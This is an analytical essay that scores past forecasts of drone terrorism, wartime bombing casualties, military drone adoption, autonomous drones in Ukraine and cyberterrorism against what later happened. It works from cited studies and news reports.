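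The other was the kind of small aeroplane that hobbyists build from kits, which terrorists would convert to fly without a pilot. This worried him more because kit planes were easy to buy and American air defences were poor at dealing with small aircraft. But he thought the conversion would take at least two years of determined effort and some outside help. He called it a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present", and warned that the probability could rise because new companies were starting to sell everything the conversion required.

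Gormley wanted governments to restrict exports of the equipment that lets an aircraft fly itself. The United States had proposed this to a group of 34 countries in 2003, but the proposal was too vague to win much support. Gormley mentioned model aircraft only briefly. They were harder for the authorities to notice, but they could carry a few pounds at most.

### RAND's comparison with other weapons

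In 2008 the research organisation RAND published a study of drones and cruise missiles as threats to the United States. The analysts took the attacker's point of view and compared the benefits, costs and risks of drones and missiles with those of explosive vests, car bombs and mortars. The study's summary, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), calls this method a "red analysis of alternatives", where "red" is military shorthand for the enemy.

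Card (2018), a critic and a major in the US Air Force Reserve, gives the fullest account of the comparison in *Terror from Above*. Card says RAND asked whether each weapon would hurt people, damage property or disrupt an activity. The answer depended on the size and type of the weapon's payload, its accuracy, and its chance of reaching the target.

Drones and missiles were useful for attacks that had to pass over a fence or wall, come from outside the country, or hit several places at once. They could also help a group sustain a long campaign or spread unconventional weapons. But most attackers don't need any of this, and RAND thought that the technology's complexity, cost and uncertainty would deter them. SpaceNews reported that RAND also pointed to the many poorly defended targets in the United States, which attackers can reach with far cheaper weapons. RAND therefore called drones and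 cruise missiles a "niche threat".

RAND also concluded that sensors and interceptors around likely targets would be expensive and would protect only very small areas, so the government should spend the money on measures that also work against other attacks, such as police investigations and recovery plans. Riki Ellison, the head of a group that campaigns for missile defence, replied that the government could do both. Aviation Week's *Rands says UAVs, cruise missiles an unlikely choice for terrorists* reports that RAND still thought the threat could not be ignored. RAND acknowledged that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had surprised Israeli and American intelligence in 2006 by hitting an Israeli ship with a cruise missile.

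Card objected that RAND had left out publicity. A terrorist who wants attention may prefer one famous, well-guarded victim to many unguarded strangers, and a drone is useful for getting past guards. The objection has some merit but seems slightly unfair, because Card also quotes RAND acknowledging that a protected target may be attractive if hitting it would greatly help the group. Attackers can also get attention by hitting unguarded targets, as the lorry attack in Nice showed.

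Card's other objection was that RAND had not allowed for a commercial boom that would make drones cheap and easy to fly. This was a better criticism, because RAND had compared the weapons of 2008, and such a comparison goes out of date when one weapon improves much faster than the rest.

### Early plots

*Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, dates the earliest documented case to 1993. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to assassinate a rival leader with sarin and experimented with a remote-control helicopter to deliver it. The cult never used the helicopter in an attack. When it released sarin on the Tokyo subway two years later, its members carried the poison onto the trains.

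Gormley cites press reports that al-Qaeda considered attacking the 2001 summit of world leaders in Genoa with remote-controlled aircraft full of explosives. He also cites a former intelligence officer who had recorded 43 cases involving 14 terrorist groups by 2002, but the list included groups that had only threatened to use a remote-controlled weapon.

In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who planned to fly model planes carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Ferdaus could buy a model plane as easily as anyone else, but his only explosives came from undercover agents who were pretending to help him.

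Rassler reviewed 13 cases involving individuals and found proven ties to al-Qaeda in only one. Groups had done more, though they mostly used drones to watch their enemies and film propaganda. This fits the sceptics' observation that terrorists are quicker to experiment with publicity than with weapons. By October 2016, Rassler could name only three groups that had successfully used an armed drone in an operation: Hezbollah, the Islamic State and Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, formerly al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. Only the Islamic State appeared to have killed anyone with one.

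### The Islamic State's programme

The Islamic State bought cheap commercial drones, adapted them to drop small explosives, and used them heavily during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in late 2016 and 2017. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, later described a 24-hour period in which about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The drones also filmed the attacks, and the group used the best footage in its propaganda.

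The Iraqi army still took Mosul in July 2017. Its American-led allies had jammed the group's drones and bombed the workshops that prepared them, and the drone programme shrank as the group lost territory. Rassler had noticed before the battle began that territory mattered. All four groups with an organised drone programme were in the eastern Mediterranean region and controlled some land, where they could store, repair and test equipment.

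His forecasts were good. He thought Hezbollah's use of a small commercial drone to drop two bombs in Syria in August 2016 might be the start of a wave, and he expected groups with many ideologies to take part. He also judged that an attack with a single remote-controlled drone was moderately likely but would probably kill few people. Ten years later, that description roughly fits most drone attacks by armed groups.

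### The attack in Caracas

On 4 August 2018, two drones exploded near a military parade in Caracas where the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, was giving a speech. Each carried about a kilogram of plastic explosive. Maduro was unhurt, and the government said seven soldiers were injured.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Approaching a “New Normal”*, a commentary published that month, said the attack might have begun an era of "terrorism by unmanned aircraft". It called further attacks with armed drones almost inevitable in the "not-so-distant future", partly because governments could supply terrorists with equipment and training. It also said, without giving probabilities, that a drone might bring down an airliner or spread germs over a stadium, that publicity might encourage imitators, and that the next assassination attempt might succeed.

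A few months earlier, Card had made a similar forecast about the United States. He called drones a "probable threat" there and imagined attacks on the Super Bowl, a concert, a school playground and a presidential inauguration. His evidence was mostly that drones could get past guards. In 2013 a small drone landed in front of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, at a campaign event, and in 2015 another crashed on the White House lawn. Neither operator seems to have wanted to hurt anyone, so Card still had to assume that someone with explosives would want to use a drone.

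Others have since attempted similar attacks. In November 2021 explosive drones hit the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who escaped serious injury. In January 2022 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen with Iranian support, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles and killed three people. The Houthis' long-range drones are closer to what Gormley had in mind than the small ones used in Caracas, and he correctly predicted that a group would need a government's help to get them. But no armed group is known to have killed a head of government with a drone.

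### Hundreds of armed groups

The wave of drone attacks came in places that were already violent. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, used drones in attacks over five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria.

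The figure of 469 can mislead, because a militia that dropped one grenade counts the same as a cartel that attacks every week. The groups must also be concentrated in a few wars, since 469 groups in 17 countries would average more than 27 per country. A country like Myanmar, where many small resistance groups are fighting the army, can add many groups to the total.

ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but judging by its own figures, fewer new groups seem to be starting to use drones. If 58 of the 469 groups started in 2025, the other 411 average about 103 a year over the previous four years, though some may have started before then and the 2025 count stopped in early December. Most groups that want drones and can get them may already have them. Attacks can still increase quickly as those groups use drones more often.

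That seems to have happened in Colombia, where dissident factions of the former FARC guerrillas and other armed groups fight the state and each other. The defence ministry counted no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, or nearly one a day. In August 2025, according to the government, a drone helped bring down a police helicopter in the department of Antioquia, and at least a dozen officers died.

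These totals depend on how officials count. If three drones drop grenades on the same police station in one day, that could be three attacks or one. An outside organisation working from published reports would probably count fewer attacks, since it would miss any that no journalist reported. The ministry also has some reason to count generously if it wants money for defences, and it may have recorded no attacks in 2023 partly because officials were not yet counting carefully. Still, changes in counting probably don't entirely explain an increase from 61 to 333 in one year.

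Other regions have followed a similar path:

- In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, an al-Qaeda affiliate called JNIM has dropped explosives from small drones on soldiers and militias in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023.
- In north-western Pakistan, militants have used commercial drones to drop explosives on police and army posts.
- Mexican cartels have attacked rivals, soldiers and villages with drones since about 2020.
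- In Rio de Janeiro, police said that a gang dropped explosives on them from drones during a large raid in October 2025.

Gangs are the most surprising users, because none of the early forecasts was about them. Gormley, RAND and Card all wrote about terrorists who wanted to hurt a government. A cartel mostly wants to frighten a rival or keep the police out of an area, so a weapon that can do this every week is useful even if it seldom kills many people.

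### What became easier

The price of drones fell first. According to Gormley, an autopilot of the kind Iraq acquired cost about $5,000 in the early 2000s, not including the aircraft. Card reported in 2018 that hobbyists could assemble a complete drone with a camera and autopilot for $2,000 to $10,000. Shops now sell ready-made camera drones for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a group can afford to crash drones and learn from the crashes.

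Gormley considered making an aircraft fly itself the greatest difficulty for terrorists, and expected it to take them two years. Manufacturers then solved that problem for civilian uses such as wedding photography. Card describes an experiment by the engineer Missy Cummings in which passers-by, after three minutes of instruction, could fly a small drone with a phone and identify people through its camera. Companies had put much of the tacit knowledge into the software that came with each drone.

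Armed groups elsewhere can learn from the war in Ukraine, where both armies use small drones in enormous numbers and publish videos of the results. A commander in Colombia or Mali can see what works without experimenting himself. Some foreign volunteers have also come home with experience of flying drones in combat, and officials have investigated reports that cartel members enlisted to learn how. It is hard to say how much the war contributed to armed groups' use of drones, because the Islamic State had a working drone programme five years before Russia's full-scale invasion, and cheaper drones would have spread anyway.

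Export controls, the remedy Gormley favoured, did little to stop any of this. He was thinking of specialised equipment that a few aerospace companies sold to a few customers. By the time armed groups wanted drones in large numbers, consumer drones had the same abilities, and governments could hardly restrict them without also restricting farmers, surveyors and film-makers.

### What is still difficult

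Small drones can't carry much. The drones in Caracas carried a kilogram of explosive each, while a car bomb can carry hundreds. A small load can kill a person or damage a vehicle, but attackers who want to kill dozens at once have more destructive options. Rassler listed limited range, flying time and payload as one of three reasons terrorists had not done more harm with drones by 2016. His other reasons were the choices terrorists made and the defences governments had developed.

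Those defences have improved, particularly jamming, which interferes with the radio signals drones depend on. Jamming is common at military bases and around important politicians, but it can also disrupt other people's equipment, and no government can afford to protect every street. Armies and armed groups also keep adapting to jamming, so a defence that works one year may fail the next.

Drones crash and batteries wear out, so attackers have to keep replacing them. Above all, they still need explosives. Guerrillas already have grenades, but someone in a peaceful country has to make or steal explosives, and many ordinary bomb plots fail at that step. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged a man in Nashville with planning to destroy an electricity substation with a drone. As in the Ferdaus case 13 years earlier, his supposed accomplices were working for the FBI. Drones had become far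 cheaper and better between the two cases, but that did not make explosives easier to get.

A drone attack can also leave evidence that helps police find the attacker. The attacker may be far from the target when the drone arrives, but has to buy the equipment, practise with it and launch it from somewhere, and the wreckage often survives. The risk of being traced matters a great deal to an attacker who hopes to escape, but hardly at all to a militia whose enemies already know where it is.

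Drones are more effective in war zones than in peaceful countries partly because attackers in war zones can launch them repeatedly. Suppose a drone has a 5 per cent chance of hitting its target. A militia that sends ten a day will hit a target about once every two days (10 × 0.05 = 0.5), and it can replace the drones it loses. A lone attacker who sends one drone in a peaceful city has a 95 per cent chance of failure, and the police will then be looking for him.

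### The drone at Leipzig/Halle airport

Late on 4 August 2026, staff at Leipzig/Halle airport in eastern Germany found a drone carrying explosives on the ground by the south runway. It was close to Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes, which carry military supplies. The airport closed both runways and diverted several flights, and specialists defused the device. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone with Explosives Found at German Airport* (2026) quotes Germany's top security official calling the incident a "new quality of danger".

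Investigators soon found signs of a larger operation. The Straits Times' *German investigators find third drone, explosives after failed airport attack, media say* (2026) cites German media reports that investigators found another drone west of the airport on 14 August, along with about 50 grams of a suspected military explosive. They also suspected that a further drone had hit a DHL cargo plane soon after the airport's temporary shutdown.

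On 1 September the German government blamed Russia. According to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026), the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the drone's design, parts, explosives and detonator matched those used in other Russian operations and in Russia's war in Ukraine. He thought experts had prepared the device, but "low-level" agents had carried out the attack. Germany ordered the closure of the Russian consulate in Bonn. Moscow denies involvement. The German government has not published the intelligence behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't fully check it.

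Investigators have since identified two suspects. Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported in September that one of them had apparent links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In November the Federal Criminal Police Office appealed for help in finding an unidentified third person. *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026), a German news report, describes someone who rode an electric bicycle near the airport between 31 July and 4 August, wearing a thick jacket and gloves despite the heat. Police have found a probable launch site and more equipment that they think the attackers used. No similar attack in Germany seems to have become public since, although federal prosecutors have examined whether another incident was connected.

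If Germany is right about Russia, a government supplied the expertise and explosives that Ferdaus and the man in Nashville lacked, so the case shows little about what terrorists can do alone. The division of labour resembles violence-as-a-service, with a distant organiser who is hard to arrest and local helpers who are easier to catch. Even so, the drone did not explode, and it lay beside the runway until somebody noticed it. Two years earlier, an incendiary parcel had caught fire at the same airport and burned a freight container, in a plot that Western officials also attribute to Russia. The parcel did more damage than the drone, which is the kind of comparison RAND had recommended in 2008.

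### Who was right, and where

The forecasters had different places in mind, so a single verdict on drones would be unfair to most of them.

| Forecast | War zones and areas of gang violence | Peaceful countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gormley, about 2005: terrorists could turn aircraft into unmanned weapons, and the risk may grow | Arrived in another form | Not arrived |
| RAND, 2008: drones are a "niche threat" to the United States | Outside the forecast | Correct so far |
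| Card, 2018: terrorist drone attacks on the United States are probable | Outside the forecast | Not arrived |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2018: more drone terrorism is almost inevitable | Arrived on time | Not arrived, apart from failed attempts |

Gormley's forecasts can be scored only on a generous reading, because he set no date and described the danger as unlikely at the time. He was right that flight technology would improve quickly and that long-range weapons would require a government's help. But he expected the danger to come from converted aeroplanes and gave little attention to model aircraft, so a planner who followed his advice closely would have watched the wrong products. Drones descended from model aircraft now carry out most of the attacks.

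RAND was right about the United States, where no terrorist is known to have killed anyone with a drone. Its study was about threats to American territory, so the hundreds of attacks in Colombia don't contradict it. But one of its two main reasons, that drones were expensive, complicated and uncertain, mostly no longer applies. Terrorists in the United States still don't use them, so the other reason, the abundance of easier targets, probably explains more than RAND could have known in 2008.

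It is a little early to be sure that Card was wrong. Suppose "probable" meant a 50 per cent chance of a deadly attack in the United States within ten years, and a reader of RAND would have said 10 per cent. The chance of no such attack in the eight and a half years since the spring of 2018 would then be about 55 per cent on Card's figure and 91 per cent on the RAND reader's. The lack of an attack therefore favours RAND, but by less than two to one.

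The Foreign Policy Research Institute's forecast quickly came true in war zones, but it was easy to make there because the Islamic State, Hezbollah and the Houthis had all used drones already. It also described more alarming scenarios, such as a drone bringing down an airliner or spreading germs over a crowd, but none is known to have happened.

RAND's remaining reason could also weaken. Card notes that RAND expected attackers to choose their methods according to the defences they faced. Since the attack in Nice, cities have been putting up barriers against vehicles, which don't stop drones. If easy targets become harder to reach on the ground, more attackers in peaceful countries will have a reason to use drones, although they will still have to find explosives.

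## Whether armies escape the obstacles that slow criminals

Armies don't need to steal explosives or hide from the police, and a rich one can spend billions on engineers, factories and training. If criminals and terrorists fail mainly because they lack these advantages, forecasts about armies should come true much more often. If the technology itself is the obstacle, armies should run into it too, even though they spend more.

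### The bombing forecast of the 1930s

Between the world wars, British officials expected the next war to begin with an enormous air attack on London. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of an official history, traces their casualty forecast to German raids on the city in 1917 and 1918. Sixteen night raids had caused about 52 casualties per ton of bombs. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to 50, applied it to any densely populated area, and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

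From then on, officials multiplied 50 by the tonnage of bombs they thought the enemy could drop. Their estimate of that tonnage rose from 75 tons a day in 1922 to 150 in 1934 and 644 in 1937. By then, according to the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the 50 came from. The Committee of Imperial Defence assumed in 1937 that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) calculates from slightly later official figures that an attack launched on 3 September 1939 would have caused more than 1.1 million casualties that month.

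To prepare for this, the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939. The police wanted about 17,000 troops to prevent panic and control the crowds leaving London, and a committee of psychiatrists thought mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

The mass attack came in September 1940, a year later than expected. Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* puts civilian deaths in Britain at about 60,000 for the whole war, a tenth of the number forecast in 1937, even though the Germans dropped about twice the weight of bombs that the forecast implies. At 50 casualties a ton, it implies about 36,000 tons in sixty days, and the Germans dropped an estimated 71,000 tons over the whole war.

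The biggest error was therefore the multiplier. In London and other large cities in 1940 and 1941, each ton caused 15 to 20 casualties, and elsewhere it presumably caused far fewer. Titmuss found several faults in the original figure of 50:

- More than 40 per cent of the casualties came from just two raids.
- The total included 130 people hurt or killed by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 in a rush for a shelter.
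- The raiders had probably dropped about 24.5 tons, while the Air Staff assumed 21.

Correcting the last two faults reduces the rate to about 38 a ton, still twice the actual rate. A fixed rate was also wrong in principle, because people leave a city under attack or take shelter, so later bombs hit fewer of them.

In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties a ton, based on a few terrible raids on Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later, shortly before the war with Germany, the Home Office received figures for nearly all the bombing of Barcelona, which gave 17.2 casualties a ton. British cities went on to suffer almost exactly that rate, but Titmuss could not tell whether all the ministries concerned ever saw the figures.

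The planners also misjudged the kind of harm bombing would do. Officials had thought hard about coffins and mass panic, but the panic never came, and the number of homeless people surprised them. For every civilian the bombs killed, about 35 lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily. Shelters and evacuation saved some lives, which partly explains the low death toll. Titmuss also blames exaggerated ideas of German strength and a lack of research on the effects of bombs.

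The forecast of 600,000 deaths in sixty days rates as "not arrived". The broader fear, that bombers would kill civilians by the hundred thousand, came true in another form when Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand people in Germany and several hundred thousand in Japan. The American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 100,000 in one night with fewer than 2,000 tons of bombs, far more per ton than even the British planners had assumed. The forecasters thought Germany already had, in 1939, a bombing capacity that the richest countries needed several more years of war to build.

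### Marking one's own work

Governments sometimes overstate how accurate their forecasts were. In June 1940 two British scientists predicted the results of a raid on Coventry by 500 bombers. A government publication later said that the real raid had "exactly confirmed" their forecast. Titmuss notes that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the scientists had assumed.

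Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tried to score forecasts more systematically. They collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a US Army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as achieved if someone in any developed country had demonstrated a finished system, put it on sale or used it in operations, even as an experiment.

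The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 found a similar gap. It attributed the gap to computers, which were already getting steadily cheaper and better, so forecasters only had to extend the trend.

The score of 0.76 came from a much easier test than the one applied to misuse forecasts, whose record looks far worse. Under this rule, a forecast that terrorists would shoot down airliners with portable missiles would be judged only on whether such missiles existed, and would score a perfect 1. Kott and Perconti also cite a study that required each event to happen close to its predicted date, in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

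Kott and Perconti's method has other weaknesses. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", and they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. The assessors worked for the army that uses such forecasts to guide its research, and Kott and Perconti held senior posts at its research laboratory. Their conclusion that long-range forecasts are useful for managing research may be true, but soldiers might have given lower scores if asked whether the same technologies had changed combat.

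One of the five sources was a book from 2000 by Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution. Many of his colleagues then believed in a "revolution in military affairs", in which computers, sensors and precision weapons would transform war as completely as tanks and aircraft carriers had. O'Hanlon doubted it. He predicted how far 29 technologies would advance by 2020, and later graded his own predictions in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018). On his scale, "moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that armies could do important things they previously couldn't attempt.

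| Prediction in 2000 | Number of technologies | His verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 moderate, 2 high |
| High | 8 | 7 moderate, 1 revolutionary (robotics) |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 revolutionary (computer hardware and software) |

In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) judged the thrust of his estimates mostly correct. His central claim, that most military technology would change slowly, held up. But by his own scoring, he got 19 of the 29 predictions right, and all eight of his "high" predictions were wrong. Rating every technology "moderate" would have got 24 right but missed the technologies that mattered most.

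His two admitted failures are more useful than the total. He underestimated robotics because he had studied technologies one at a time and missed what small computers would make possible in aircraft. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable computers would make their owners, which he later thought might be the most consequential development of the period. This does not count against him in the table, because he had not listed that vulnerability as a technology.

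Outsiders can be much harsher. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon’s Joint Vision 2020* called the US military's plan for 2020 "naive, shortsighted, and self-indulgent". The article is an opinion piece with no scoring rule, so it is no more reliable than a friendly self-assessment. A fair test would need outside judges and scoring rules written in advance.

### Why the US military took so long to adopt drones

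American engineers have built pilotless military aircraft since the First World War. In the doctoral thesis *Innovation, technology and security*, Vincent (2019) asks why these machines stayed marginal for so long. They were useful in the Vietnam War, when Lightning Bug reconnaissance drones flew 3,435 combat sorties and took 93 per cent of the bomb-damage photographs during the heavy raids on North Vietnam in late 1972. The military also experimented with armed drone helicopters. Yet five years after the war, the United States had no operational drones of this kind.

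Part of the reason was technical. Radio control worked only while nothing blocked the path between the drone and its operator, and drones that flew further often could not determine their position. Landing was another problem. The Lightning Bug had no wheels, so a helicopter had to catch it by its parachute in mid-air, which made every flight expensive. Most of these difficulties eased in the 1980s and 1990s, largely because of satellite navigation, satellite communications and better computers, which engineers had developed mainly for other purposes.

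The other reasons were organisational. After Vietnam, American planners returned to preparing for a war with the Soviet Union in Europe. Air defences there would have shot down simple drones, so the planners demanded complicated ones. The army's Aquila began in the 1970s as a small reconnaissance drone, but several branches of the army wanted different things from it. The army added a radio link that an enemy couldn't jam and protection against the effects of nuclear weapons. Contractors also promised unrealistically low prices to win the work. The army cancelled Aquila in 1987, after about 13 years and more than $1 billion, although by Vincent's account it had just become extremely capable.

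Drones also lacked a powerful backer in the military. Two air force commands competed for the Lightning Bugs, and the winner soon gave them up because of their cost. Satellites took over much of the most important reconnaissance. Arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union discouraged the development of armed drones by defining cruise missiles broadly enough to include them.

A popular explanation is that pilots opposed machines that might replace them. Vincent found plenty of anecdotes about this attitude but little evidence that it stopped any programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* describes a history by Thomas Ehrhard that rejects the explanation entirely. Ehrhard worked for the air force's chief of staff, so he was hardly neutral, but the air force did spend heavily on drones. In a talk the magazine also reported, he called the military's interest in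 them "a cyclical phenomenon".

As late as 2000, Ehrhard doubted that the Predator, the latest American drone, had a long-term future. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States wanted to watch and kill individuals in remote places with weak air defences, and the Predator suited that task very well. Anyone who gave forecasts 25 years to come true would have dismissed drone warfare in the late 1970s, a generation too early. That limit works better for products that anyone can buy than for weapons that a few large organisations must choose to adopt.

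### Slaughterbots and the war in Ukraine

In November 2017 campaigners against autonomous weapons, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, unidentified attackers send swarms of palm-sized drones against politicians and students. The drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. The film is a scenario, but an open letter that Russell and many other AI researchers signed in 2015 came closer to a forecast. It called autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and said it was only a matter of time before terrorists had them.

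By 2026 small drones were killing and wounding people in very large numbers in Ukraine. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and 25 October, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry says it has a video of every strike and that officials verified each one. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and a video of an explosion does not always show how badly anyone was hurt. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's specialist drone branch, says it struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November alone.

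The share of all casualties caused by drones is harder to estimate. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that Russia lost a record 2,980 troops to all causes on 8 November. The ministry's October figure averages about 1,110 drone casualties a day. If the two counts are comparable, drones caused at least 37 per cent of Russian losses in October, and probably a good deal more, since average daily losses are below the record. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides.

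There seems to be no public count of how many of these attacks are autonomous. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies use drones with AI. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and no operator needed"), Ukrainian soldiers describe a system that detects a target from a kilometre away and steers the drone towards it, in some cases with no operator. In September 2026 the news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant connection") that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. These accounts are compatible if a person usually chooses the target or the area and the software completes the attack.

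This design is largely a response to jamming. The radio link often fails just before the drone reaches its target. One solution is to connect pilot and drone with a long optical fibre, which jamming doesn't affect but which limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. Another is to let onboard software finish the attack after the link fails. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("The development can no longer be stopped") reports that the use of AI-guided drones is growing and that jamming may become less effective as a result. Jamming, a defence against drones, has thus given both armies a strong reason to make them more autonomous. *Slaughterbots* warned more about people choosing such weapons for their anonymity and scale.

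Bad weather remains a problem even for an army with this much practice. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drone forces' count fell from 688 on 12 November to 437 the next day, when Russian troops attacked under cover of fog. Armies also still need other forces. According to *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026), O'Hanlon now speaks of a "close fight revolution" but still sees limits to how far drones can replace troops and vehicles that advance and take ground.

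Sudan's army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, rely on foreign suppliers for drone technology, so neither had to solve the engineering problems that delayed American drones for decades. The conflict monitor ACLED reports that the army gets its technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the paramilitaries get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's count of at least 2,670 deaths from drones in 2025, including civilians. Deaths had risen by 600 per cent in a year and attacks by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people as before. Better weapons or a change of targets could explain this. The figures do not suggest that the drones choose their own targets.

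| Forecast or scenario | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015: autonomous weapons are feasible within years | Arrived on time, in a limited form |
| Open letter, 2015: terrorists will eventually have them | Too vague to score, because it gives no date |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017: swarms hunt chosen civilians in peaceful cities | A scenario, and nothing like it is known to have happened |

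President Zelenskyy has since warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. His warning includes a date, but "lead" could mean anything from suggesting targets to commanding an army.

### What money can and can't remove

An army has the money and legal status to avoid most of the obstacles that stop a plotter in a peaceful country. It has explosives, places to practise and no fear of arrest. Like a militia at war, it can also keep launching drones when most of them miss.

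Money solves engineering problems more slowly. The United States funded drone research for decades, but the Predator became practical only when satellites and computers were good enough. Similarly, the Soviet Union got little from two decades of work on engineered germs. A rich organisation can afford to keep trying until the missing technology appears, but a criminal usually can't.

A large budget can even worsen disagreements within an organisation, because it attracts more people who want a say in how to spend it. A militia can buy a camera drone without the approval of three branches of an army. War seems to overcome this obstacle, since commanders who are losing soldiers will accept an imperfect weapon they would have rejected in peacetime.

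Unlike most criminals, armies also face an enemy with money of its own. A terrorist needs a weapon to work once against people who aren't expecting it, while an army needs it to work every day against opponents who study the wreckage and change their defences within weeks. So a weapon can be very successful in war and still fall short of forecasts that assumed the enemy wouldn't adapt, as the British planners assumed when they multiplied every ton by 50.

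Technology that armies develop at great expense may later become cheap for everyone else. If the software that guides a drone through jamming ends up in ordinary products, as autopilots did, armed groups will get it without paying for the research. They would then need less skill to hit a target.

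## Whether automation has given unskilled offenders expert abilities

Nearly everything an expert hacker does happens on a computer, so software might one day do it all for someone with no expertise. Forecasters worried about what terrorists could do through computer networks long before capable AI models existed.

### The electronic Pearl Harbor

In the 1990s American officials and consultants began warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple the country's power supply, banks or communications. They usually gave no date, so their warning is too vague to score. In May 2009 President Obama said that acts of terror could come from a few keystrokes as well as from suicide vests, and called this "a weapon of mass disruption". He said only what could happen, so his warning was a scenario.

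A more detailed forecast came out eleven days after the attacks of September 2001. A Dartmouth College team led by Michael Vatis, who had founded the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, saw a "strong possibility" of cyberattacks once the United States retaliated. About ten years later Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that terrorists had carried out no notable cyberattacks and that hostile governments had not retaliated with them either. The team had correctly judged that sympathisers were more likely to attack than terrorists or governments, but Healey called the sympathisers' attacks "entirely forgettable". Terrorists mostly used computers to communicate, spread propaganda and steal credit card details, which the team had noted they were already doing.

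Nobody has yet firmly attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group, though attribution can be difficult. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, apparently on behalf of the Islamic State, but French investigators later suspected Russian hackers.

One explanation is that such attacks are too hard. Healey quotes two analysts who wrote in 2002 that the planning and expertise needed for a sustained attack on infrastructure "would take years to acquire". The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 worked for the Russian state, according to Western governments, and engineers still restored the power within hours. The other explanation is that terrorists don't want to carry out such attacks. Healey thinks they prefer traditional attacks because these provide more "bang and bloodshed".

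If terrorists avoid cyberattacks because they lack the skill, AI could remove that obstacle, but if they simply prefer bombs, easier hacking will change little. The history of ransomware favours the second explanation. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States to shut it down for several days. Terrorists could have tried to rent similar tools, but none is known to have caused comparable disruption. Gangs might refuse to rent to terrorists, though, because they would attract far more police attention.

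### Skill for rent

Offenders can rent tools of this kind through cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made tools and help. Hughes and colleagues, the Cambridge and Scottish researchers who applied the six-stage model of criminal innovation to AI, describe how it developed. In the 1980s a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. In the 1990s beginners started using tools that others had made, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to use, so sellers had to help their customers. Eventually sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the results.

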